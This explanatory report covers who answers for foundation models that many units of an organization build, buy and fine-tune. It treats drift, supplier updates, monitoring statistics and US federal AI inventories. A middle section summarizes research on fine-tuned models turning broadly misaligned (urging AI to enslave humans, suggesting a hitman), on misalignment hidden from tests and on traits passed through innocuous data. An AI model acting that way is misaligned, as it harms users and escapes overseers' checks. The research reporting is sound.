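# Who answers for AI models when many parts of a large organization build, buy and adapt them

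## What does it mean for ownership of an AI system to be fragmented?

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that many products and systems run on. Few organizations train one. Most use somebody else's, through a chat assistant, software with a model built in, or a version their own staff have trained further. A large organization often uses all three at once, in different departments and under different contracts, all based on the same few models.

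Ownership of an AI system is fragmented when different people, who may never have met, know about it, monitor it, can change it and have to answer for it. Even if each of them does their own job properly, nobody has both the knowledge and the power to respond when the model begins to behave differently or someone puts it to a new task. A foundation model usually stays the legal property of its developer wherever it runs, so knowing who legally owns it does little to help a hospital or a ministry work out whom to call when the outputs go wrong.

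### From the model to the decision

Researchers often describe these arrangements as a supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organization "upstream" of another if it provides something the other's AI work materially depends on. They searched more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organizations with such ties. These ties look more like a web than a chain, because the same company can be upstream in one deal and downstream in another. However, the map treats each organization as a single point, so it mostly leaves out the divisions within a ministry or company, which matter here.

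Six layers lie between a foundation model and a decision, and three of them are inside the organization that uses the model. The table's outside layers draw on *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), which identifies which company holds which information. The inside layers follow a common arrangement, though organizations differ.

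| Layer | What it usually sees | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trains the model | Its own training and tests; little of what customers do with the model | The model, and how long it stays available |
| Cloud host, which runs the model on its servers | The traffic, within the privacy customers expect | Settings, filters, access |
| Integrator, which builds another company's model into a product and sells that | How customers use the product | The product's instructions and data sources, and which model sits inside |
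| Central technology office | Contracts, accounts, approval forms | Who in the organization gets access |
| Unit, any part of the organization that can buy, build or run AI by itself | Outputs on its own task, and some of what follows from them | Its own instructions and further training; whether to go on using the system |
| End user, the employee who acts on an output | One answer at a time | Their own decision |

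One company can have several roles. OpenAI develops ChatGPT's models, hosts them and sells the application, while Mistral developed Mistral Large and Microsoft hosts it on its own cloud, as Stein and colleagues point out. If a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a unit can run the model on its own machines. The unit is then also the host, and the developer sees none of its use of the model.

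The law uses broader categories. The EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model providers generally have the technical expertise, while the other two know the setting. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, adds a group of overseers. Its "deployer" sets policy, assigns roles and fits the system into daily work. One manager might do all of this in a small firm, but in a large department the people who set the policy may never see the work.

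Information is also poorly shared between layers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realize it has created a risk; and some risks arise only from the combination of several suppliers' parts, so they appear when somebody uses the whole system.

System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's own message, are a good example of fragmented ownership. The developer writes some, the company that deploys the model adds more, and each typically sees only its own. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models by putting the same demographic information sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six showed more bias in their descriptions of demographic groups when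 the information was in the system prompt. An employee looking at a strange answer could not have traced it to the system prompt, because the employee never sees it.

### One department, four units

The running example is an invented department that licenses and inspects businesses. Four of its units depend on the same foundation model, M.

- Unit A buys a chat tool built on M, which its staff use to draft letters and summarize documents.
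- Unit B fine-tunes M: it trains the model further on several thousand old complaints, so that it sorts new complaints by urgency.
- Unit C buys a contractor's product that looks for errors in license applications. The product has M inside.
- Unit D copies B's fine-tuned version and uses it to decide which premises to inspect first.

Each unit checks 500 outputs a month. That makes 2,000 across the department, but nobody puts the four samples side by side.

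Four terms describe what can go wrong. Drift is a change in how, or how well, a system behaves after approval, without anyone deciding to change its purpose. For example, B's version might start to rate polite complaints as less urgent than angry ones. Repurposing is using a model or system for a task it wasn't approved for, as D does. An orphaned model still runs or is still available, but no current person or office maintains it or answers for it. B's version becomes one if B abandons it and D keeps using it. A shared dependency is the reliance of several systems on one underlying model, so that a change to the model affects all of them. The department has a shared dependency on M.

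### Four meanings of "owning" a model

Somebody who asks this department "who owns M?" might want to know any of four things.

They might want to know who is aware that the model is there. The central technology office keeps an inventory of the AI that the department runs. A's chat tool and B's version are on it because both went through approval. C's product is listed under the contractor's brand name, with no mention of M. D's copy is not listed, though D's staff and the analyst in B who sent it know about it. Anyone working from the inventory would count two systems that depend on M when there are four. The developer does not know that a version of its model now ranks restaurant kitchens for inspection.

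Or they might want to know who monitors M's behavior. Here the department looks better, since all four units check outputs. But C's staff cannot tell whether an odd result comes from M or from the contractor's own software, and D's checkers have no record of how B's version behaved when it was new. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, sees a general problem with the usual advice that organizations should monitor their AI continuously. When the model comes from an outside provider, that advice makes the organization responsible for monitoring a model it doesn't change and can't see being changed.

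The question could also be about power, and those who can stop a model often cannot repair it. The developer can alter M or retire it. The contractor can replace M with another model without asking C. B can retrain its version, and A can cancel a subscription. D can switch off its copy but cannot repair it, because B has the training examples and the people who understand them.

How much control a developer has over a model depends on where the model runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a federal appeals court in 2026 that it has no visibility into its technology and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys it, Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The statement helped Anthropic's case, since the Pentagon had accused it of interfering in military uses, but the government later backed away from its claim that the company kept secret access. When a customer instead uses a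 model through the developer's own online service, the developer can change the model at any time, and the customer has only a name with which to request it.

Last, they might be asking who has to answer for M. B's project lead signed an approval form and is therefore the owner of record, the person the department's documents list as responsible. But the form covers only sorting complaints, so if D's ranking leaves a dangerous kitchen uninspected for a year, the documents list either the wrong person or nobody as responsible for it.

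Suppose an inspector in D notices that the ranking has become odd. The inspector can do little beyond ignoring it. B could retrain the model, but B's complaints look fine. The developer might be able to explain what changed if anyone asked. The only person named on paper never agreed to rank kitchens.

All large organizations divide work like this. Hospitals do not build their own scanners, and Cen and colleagues note that AI supply chains arise because specialists are more efficient. But a hospital can usually assume that the scanner it tested last year is the scanner it has now, whereas a model that somebody else runs can change after the hospital tests it, without anyone at the hospital doing anything.

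### What it takes to answer for something

People use "accountability" loosely, often as a compliment. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, the political scientist Mark Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether accountability was present. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what they did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

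The actor can be a person or an organization. The forum might be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, even if they never come, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

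Much of what organizations call AI accountability would fail this demanding test. Publishing an inventory is a form of transparency that may help a forum do its work, but it does not oblige anyone to explain anything. An owner of record has no forum to answer to unless somebody with authority questions that person. In the invented department, for example, B's lead filled in a form once and has heard nothing since.

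Bovens also separates accountability from control, which includes orders and incentives given in advance. Facchini argues that the two are harder to separate, because holding someone to account for a system assumes that they decide when and how it changes. A firm that buys its model from a provider has to explain something it does not control. That seems right about the model, but it seems to excuse the buyer too much. Unit C did not choose what the contractor put inside the product, but it chose the product, decided how many outputs to check and decided to keep using it. It can explain those decisions to a forum. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly argues that responsibility should follow each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without excusing the user.

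### The problem of many hands

Even a forum with full powers has to find the right actor. The standard account of why this is hard is *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. He argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern government does that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually get around this by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everyone together, but Thompson thought that both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask about each official separately whether their act or omission helped to cause the result, and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

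Everyone in the hypothetical department has an excuse when asked those questions. The analyst in B who shared the model did not choose D's task, D's manager relied on a model the department had already approved, and the central office never received a form.

In a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) gave two reasons to think such excuses are weaker than they look. First, whether anyone is responsible can depend on how broadly we describe the failure. Perhaps nobody is responsible for "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but somebody may well be responsible for skipping the usual safety precautions at the well. Similarly, nobody may be to blame for everything that follows from a bad inspection list, but D's manager is plainly to blame for starting to use the copy without testing it on inspections. Second, ignorance is a weak excuse when a fault is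 so common in organizations that any competent official should expect it. Staff borrowing a handy tool from the next office is surely one such fault. Thompson concedes, however, that those who knew about a defect may have had no power to fix it, and those with the power may not have known, so everyone's shares of the blame can still add up to less than the harm.

Bovens adds that, over time, officials join a committee, follow the rules they find, add some of their own, and often leave before anyone can see that those rules worked badly. The organization's conduct is then a mix of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold to account the organization as a whole, its head, any member at all, or each person for their own part. Bovens considers the last option the fairest, though it requires finding out who did what. Holding the organization to account is much quicker, and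 Thompson does not object to it as long as the forum also holds individuals to account. If only the organization is responsible, its members are all equally guilty or all equally excused, and some of them will have to make the repairs anyway.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which describes it as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she coauthored, examines how all four apply to machine learning.

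The problem of many hands arises at several levels in software. No single person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail too. Foundation models add another level, because a model that is already the work of many people becomes one component in somebody else's system. Cooper and colleagues note that it then becomes hard to say where the maker's duty to state the limits of proper use ends and the user's duty to check begins. B and D could disagree about where that line falls.

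Nissenbaum uses "bugs" to mean the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard for which nobody is at fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because some error is unavoidable in a statistical system. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. Its makers can attribute any missed tumor to the expected 6 percent error rate. If accuracy falls after release, they can call that a bug too, even when the real cause is negligence.

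It is also easy to blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Once people can say "the system ranked it low", they tend to stop looking for the person who decided to use the ranking.

Her remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their license terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Some vendors also refuse outside audits because their systems are trade secrets. For unit C, this could mean the contractor can lawfully decline to say which model is inside the product.

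Researchers disagree about whether such barriers can be removed. *No One to Blame* (2026) sets out nine categories of conditions under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved. One way it fails is that roles, teams and levels inside a single organization share responsibility until no one is answerable. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful, and regard tracing a harm back through a reused model as a technical challenge that people can solve. They point out that computer scientists could have dismissed unfair discrimination by algorithms as another bug but largely chose to work on it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, attributes part of what it calls a "nobody's fault" environment to poor record-keeping, which can be fixed.

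The hopeful view fits at least part of the invented department. D's copy is invisible because nobody recorded it, and a one-line entry in the inventory would fix that. But the entry would not give D the training data or the people to repair the model, or oblige anyone in B to help.

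## How can a model's behavior change after it has been approved?

Unit B tested its version of M on old complaints, and the department approved it based on that test. Four kinds of change can make the test a poor guide to how the system behaves now. The cases people give the model can change. The supplier can update the model or replace it with another under the same product name. Someone can edit the instructions, data sources or tools around the model. Someone can also fine-tune the model itself. The people who make these changes are often not the ones who would notice the effects.

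### The cases change

A model's error rate can rise without any change to the model if the mix of cases it handles changes. Suppose B's version gets 1 percent of ordinary complaints wrong but 11 percent of complaints about delivery-only kitchens, which hardly existed when B collected its training examples. If the share of complaints about these kitchens grows from one in ten to one in five, the overall error rate rises from 2 percent to 3 percent.

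This change comes from outside the organization, so no layer makes it. The unit is best placed to notice it because its staff read the complaints and sometimes learn which ones were really urgent. The central technology office sees only the same contract and version number as last year. But the unit will also miss the change if it only repeats the approval test, because that test uses old complaints, few of which involve delivery kitchens.

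*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of cases and a set of recent ones. Comparing the two scores also helps explain a drop in performance. If only the score on the recent cases falls, the incoming cases have probably changed, but if the score on the fixed set falls too, somebody has changed the system.

### The supplier changes the model

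The developer or the cloud host makes this kind of change, often out of the customer's sight.

In the best-known early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one test, they asked the models to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The June version of GPT-4 rarely showed its working and called almost every number composite. Its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. On other tasks, GPT-4 got better at questions that require combining several facts and became less willing to answer sensitive questions.

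Many people took this to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the paper's first version, objected that the paper had measured the model's habits rather than its ability. The first version tested only prime numbers, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 100 percent. The reply added 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" while the June one almost always guessed "composite". In most cases, neither did the divisions needed to check whether a number was prime. The results showed that the model's usual guess had changed, but gave no evidence that it had lost any ability.

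The 84 percent comes from a revised version of the paper that includes composite numbers, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so more than half were even and easy to spot, whereas the test in the reply excluded every number with a factor below 30. A model could do well on the revised test by spotting the easy composites and guessing "prime" for the rest. The objection therefore seems mostly right about ability. It is less reassuring for anyone who depends on the model, because software built around one behavior can break when that behavior changes, as noted in the reply itself.

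The March and June models also had separate dated names, so the comparison shows that versions differ, not that a supplier changed what it delivered under a fixed name. Facchini tested for such a change by sending a dated version of GPT-4.1 the same 5,400 requests, identical to the last character, in September 2025 and again a year later. Each request asked for a decision on investing in a startup, and only the founder's name and university varied. Taken together, the nine effects of gender, origin and university differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The bonus for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth. A repeat five weeks after the second round found no detectable further change.

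This is decent evidence that something changed while the model's name stayed the same, but it doesn't show what changed. No single effect passed Facchini's strictest statistical correction, and the 2025 records lack the supplier's own label for the model that answered. OpenAI says in its documentation that infrastructure changes, made a few times a year, can alter the output of an unchanged model.

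Larger changes can also happen. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two rounds of the same test, in which a simulated user drifts into delusion over a long conversation. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. By October, the ratio had reversed, though the model's name had not changed. ChatGPT-4o's behavior barely changed over the same period. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts and an AI grader, but grading noise is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

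In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 online model services and recorded the probabilities of the first piece of text in the reply. Over more than four months, they flagged 37 suspected changes to the models, none of them at OpenAI. Nearly all affected models with public weights, which users might have expected to be the most stable. When the researchers asked some of the suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

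*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which needs only a model's replies. It uses inputs for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words, because even a tiny change in the model can then change which word it favors. Eight of the 53 services the researchers watched changed within 23 days. One change matched a host's public log, which recorded that requests for one Mistral model now went to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year, so a central technology office could easily afford them, but it would still have to work out whether a change mattered. Unit C could probably not run such checks at all, since it reaches M only through the contractor's product.

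In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) moved programming requests between versions of Anthropic's Claude models. One version returned JavaScript where the request called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A contractor would notice such changes quickly because its software would stop working. A gradual shift in which applications the model treats as suspicious would be harder to notice because it wouldn't break anything.

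When a supplier retires a model, even customers who chose a fixed version have to change. Within a year of Facchini's first round of tests, suppliers had retired two of the four models tested, and a host had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. OpenAI has scheduled the fourth, GPT-4.1, for shutdown in January 2027. OpenAI and Mistral each had a policy of giving six months' notice but gave three. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model. Since October 8, 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in its changelog, but the model's responses do not indicate it.

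When one model replaces another, the old model's bias can persist in a different form. The DeepSeek model that Facchini tested in 2025 gave the founders it funded from elite universities about €30,000 more than the other founders it funded. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but the gap in how often it funded the two groups grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that most of the bias had gone.

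### Someone edits the instructions, data sources or tools

The developer, the integrator and the unit can each make this kind of change, and the others usually don't see it. The model stays the same, so testing the model alone won't detect the change.

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a likely example of a system prompt update changing a model's behavior. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far the model validated a piece of ethnonationalist pseudoscience. In October 2025, the scores on Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later they all fell between 70 and 75, while the average for the same model through the programming interface stayed at 24.8. Musk then shared a post that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. The company published no documentation of the update, so this explanation is plausible but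 unconfirmed. A developer who tested Grok only through the programming interface would not have seen the change.

A model can behave very differently in a chat application than through a programming interface, even when nobody has just edited anything. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat application as through the programming interface. If the central office tests a model through one route while staff use the other, the office is in effect testing a different system.

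Edits to data sources are easier to overlook, because they don't look like changes to AI. Suppose A's chat tool looks up license fees in a shared folder, and a clerk saves last year's fee list there by mistake. The tool now quotes the wrong fees. The clerk doesn't know that the tool reads the folder, and neither the supplier nor the central office has reason to check it, so the first person to notice may be an applicant who pays the wrong fee.

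*RADE* offers a simple measure for catching edits of this kind. Run the same requests before and after the edit, and work out the share that end in a different outcome:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the outcome that version t of the whole system produces for it. If B keeps 200 old complaints and 14 of them get a different urgency rating after an edit, D is 7 percent. The new ratings may well be better, so B has to read those 14 complaints to judge the change. D also misses A's fee problem. The tool answers the question both times, so the type of outcome is the same and D stays at zero, and somebody has to check whether the answer is right.

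Outsiders can't always tell whether a provider has changed a model's configuration or replaced the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots the same questions every day. On six days in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data, wrote longer comments and scored proposed reforms lower. This suggests that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name on those days. An ordinary user could have discovered this only by asking the model about itself, and models' answers to such questions are unreliable.

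### Someone fine-tunes it

Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside a model, and the model uses those numbers for everything it does. B fine-tuned M to sort complaints, then tested how well it sorted them, and had little reason to test anything else.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In a 2025 experiment, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. But when asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave harmful or hostile answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original GPT-4o. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers called for AI to enslave humans, and one suggested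 a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They published an extended version of the work in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

In the researchers' controls, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a class on security. The researchers infer that the model learns something from the intent the examples imply, as well as from the code.

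Other researchers have reproduced the effect with other training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects produced broad misalignment with every dataset. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is a problem for any office that relies on staff to review training data, since they are most likely to miss subtle mistakes.

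The size of the effect varies widely. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about half the time with GPT-4.1 but almost never with weaker models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that an earlier test of nine open models found a rate of only 0.68 percent, compared with 0.07 percent without the fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

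B's model probably won't start giving hostile advice. The experiments mostly used artificial data that was deliberately bad, and Betley and colleagues cite a result that at least 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. A few wrong labels among several thousand old complaints fall far below that share. A system that can only output an urgency rating also has little room to give hostile advice, but this protection is lost if another unit uses the model for open-ended questions. The more realistic risk is that fine-tuning will weaken the model's safety training. Kaplan cites 2024 work by Qi and colleagues showing that this can happen even when the data is entirely harmless.

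Testing a model after fine-tuning can miss harm that the fine-tuning caused. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning turned on, one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, gave answers that looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. Its answers looked worse only when the harmful share reached 90 percent. With reasoning turned off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

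Operators often shorten or switch off a model's reasoning to save money, which can expose an existing fault. If one person fine-tuned a model and approved it in good faith, and another exposed such a fault by reducing the reasoning a year later, the second person would probably get the blame.

Tests can miss problems in other ways. In Kaplan's preliminary trial, an overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not change, although two of the seven clearly shifted. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. In GPT-4o, for example, prompts that looked like code triggered it.

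If a unit fine-tunes a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer may not know about the fine-tuning. Other units that start using the fine-tuned model, as D did, may know only that it came from B.

### Traits can pass through unrelated data

Fine-tuning can also carry behavior from one model to another through data that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same base model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, even though the numbers contained no reference to them.

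*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reviews the evidence on subliminal learning so far. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in a small open Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues then found it in one of Google's small open Gemma models. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights alone. If that is right, a unit could avoid the problem by training in a different way. But LoRA's low cost is a good reason to choose it, and customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service can't check which method they are getting, because OpenAI does not publish the details.

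In a related experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on nearly 15,000 number sequences from a model they had told to be evil. The trained model gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training data. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911, so their content may explain some of the result.

For units that share a base model, subliminal learning would mean that reading the training data is not enough to rule out passing on a bad habit. Suppose B's version has picked up a habit of treating complaints from certain neighborhoods as less serious. B uses it to write a few thousand practice letters that mention no neighborhoods, and a fifth unit fine-tunes its own copy of M on them. Even if someone in that unit reads every letter and finds nothing wrong, the habit could still pass to the new model, because both versions started from M.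 Nobody has shown this happening in a real organization, and the experimenters deliberately chose the traits of their teacher models. Still, the possibility is a reason to record which model produced a set of training data, as well as what the data contains. D copied B's whole model, so it got all of that model's habits at once.

### How large a change can a unit notice?

All of this assumes that somebody would notice if the errors increased. Whether they would depends on how many outputs they check.

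If a unit checks 500 outputs a month and its error rate rises from 2 percent to 3 percent, it would expect to find 15 errors a month instead of 10. But the measured rate also varies by chance. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or about 0.63 percentage points, so a rise of one point is about 1.6 standard errors. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, so in a typical month the unit would attribute the extra errors to chance.

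If the department combines all four units' samples, it has 2,000 outputs and the standard error halves. If the rate has risen from 2 to 3 percent in all four units, the increase is now 3.2 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance. If it has risen in only one unit, the other three dilute the change, and the combined rate rises to just 2.25 percent, an increase of 0.8 standard errors.

Pooling doesn't help detect that last fault, but the affected unit would probably miss it too, since the effect is only 1.6 standard errors. Local checks are useful for catching bigger faults in a single unit.

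| What happens | Rise in an affected unit's own 500 outputs | Rise in all 2,000 outputs together |
|---|---|---|
| All four units go from 2% to 3% | 1.6 standard errors | 3.2 standard errors |
| One unit goes from 2% to 3% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| One unit goes from 2% to 4% | 3.2 | 1.6 |

If k of m equal units have the same fault, the pooled signal is k/√m times the local one. With four units, pooling helps only if at least three have the fault.

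These figures overstate the signal a little, because they treat the 2 percent as known exactly. If a unit has to estimate it from 500 outputs in an earlier month, the rise to 3 percent is only about 1.0 standard error. With a well-established baseline, a unit working alone can combine two months of outputs, and the same rise across 1,000 outputs is about 2.3 standard errors. Working alone may therefore delay detection by a month, which could matter for rankings of restaurant kitchens. Pooling also requires the units to count errors in comparable ways, which is difficult when one drafts letters and another ranks premises.

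Pooled monitoring is therefore better at catching a small fault that affects every unit, such as a problem at a cloud host that serves all four. Local checks are better at catching a larger fault in one unit, such as a bad edit to its instructions or a new kind of complaint.

An update to M might fall between the two. If B and D run their fine-tuned version on the department's own machines, the update reaches only A and C. A and C would each see a rise of 1.6 standard errors, as would anyone who pooled all four samples. Pooling only A's and C's samples would give about 2.3, enough to raise the alarm. But someone would first have to know that C's product runs on M, and the department's inventory does not record that.

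## Do federal agencies know which AI they run and who answers for it?

Since 2020, US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI, and auditors check the lists, so outsiders can learn more about the agencies' AI than about most companies'. The lists now show roughly what civilian agencies use AI for and which office uses it. But they have no field for the name of the model inside a system or the official who accepted its risk.

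### The officials and what each one signs for

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets AI rules for federal agencies. Its current rules for civilian agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. The memorandum does not cover AI inside national security systems.

Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who can be an existing official such as the chief information officer. The officer keeps the agency's AI inventory, tracks its riskiest uses of AI and oversees compliance. About two dozen major agencies must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Its members include officials from the technology, budget, legal, privacy and civil rights offices.

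Since the chief AI officer and the board work across the whole agency, neither normally answers for a single system. OMB wants agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of each use, and encourages them to pick whoever is accountable for the results of the program that uses the AI. For the riskiest uses, that official has to sign an impact assessment, and the signer is the closest thing in the federal rules to an owner of record. Choosing someone from the program makes sense because the head of a loan program, for example, knows how a wrong decision can hurt a borrower. But that person may know little about the model and usually can't fix it.

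Under OMB's Circular A-130, an older set of rules for government computing, a senior official has to authorize each information system before it runs and accept the security risk. OMB keeps this process separate from accepting the risk of an AI use, so two people can approve the same product, one for its security and the other for whether its output is good enough to act on. If the supplier then replaces the model, each could reasonably think that the other should deal with the change.

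### What makes a use high-impact

Most of the safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a human checks the output. OMB presumes that uses in 15 categories are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, risk assessments by police, fraud detection in government services and screening of job applicants. An official who thinks such a use is not high-impact has to explain why in writing, and the chief AI officer can overrule the decision at any time.

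If the invented department were a federal agency, unit D's ranking of restaurant kitchens would probably qualify, since one of the categories covers the safety-critical functions of food safety mechanisms. D's manager could object that inspectors decide where to go and the ranking only informs them. Whether that argument works depends on how "principal basis" is interpreted, and agencies have relied heavily on that phrase.

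A high-impact use requires seven minimum practices. Before launch, the agency must test the AI and complete the impact assessment, which someone who did not help develop the AI must review. An agency that can't see inside the model can test it by sending requests and studying the answers. After launch, the agency must monitor the AI, train its operators, provide human oversight, give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. OMB wants the monitoring to detect changes to the system after deployment and changes in how people use it. Done thoroughly, this monitoring would cover the unannounced supplier updates that Chauvin and colleagues detected, but OMB asks for monitoring tests only "where feasible".

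The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm it every year. Small, short pilots are also exempt from the practices if the officer has certified them.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact uses followed the minimum practices. They had to "safely discontinue" any that did not.

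### Who can stop a system?

OMB makes each agency and its chief AI officer responsible for ending noncompliant uses, but does not specify who gives the order or what happens if the program's managers refuse. In practice, several people can stop a system for different reasons.

| Who | What they answer for | How they can stop a use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Program official who accepted the risk | One use | Stop using it |
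| Chief AI officer | Inventory, high-impact decisions, waivers | Revoke a waiver, refuse to certify a pilot, or declare a use high-impact so that it needs the safeguards |
| Security official | One information system, which may contain several uses | Withdraw the authorization to run it |
| Agency leadership | The whole agency | Order a general pause |
| Whoever controls the contract | Spending | Cancel or decline to renew |

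The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to and advises small companies, paused all its AI in March 2025 while new managers reviewed it. The last row of the table can matter more than the official roles. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) canceled the contract for one of its translation tools. The officials responsible for the tool said the IRS hadn't consulted them. The IRS kept another translation tool, but users said the canceled one had been better in some ways, such as letting them improve its glossary of tax terms.

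### From 1,200 uses to 3,611

In December 2020, President Trump signed the executive order that created the inventories. Congress required them by law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Act requires them only through 2027, though OMB's guidance has no end date. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file inventories.

The early inventories were poor. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of 23 major civilian agencies. Twenty agencies reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, of which about 200 were current. Only five of the 20 inventories had complete information for every entry, and two contained entries that the agencies later decided were not AI.

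In 2023 the White House published a list of just 710 AI uses, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology. Agencies had almost certainly not stopped using 40 percent of their AI. The totals depend heavily on what agencies think they have to report, which also makes the later growth hard to interpret.

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the increase from 2024 at 105 percent, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70 percent. The two articles start from different totals for 2024. Government Executive used the total in OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) as of December 17, 2024, which was 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. The total later rose to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, a figure given in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI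 to Work Across Federal Agencies*. The 70 percent figure is better because the lower total leaves out 376 uses that agencies reported for 2024.

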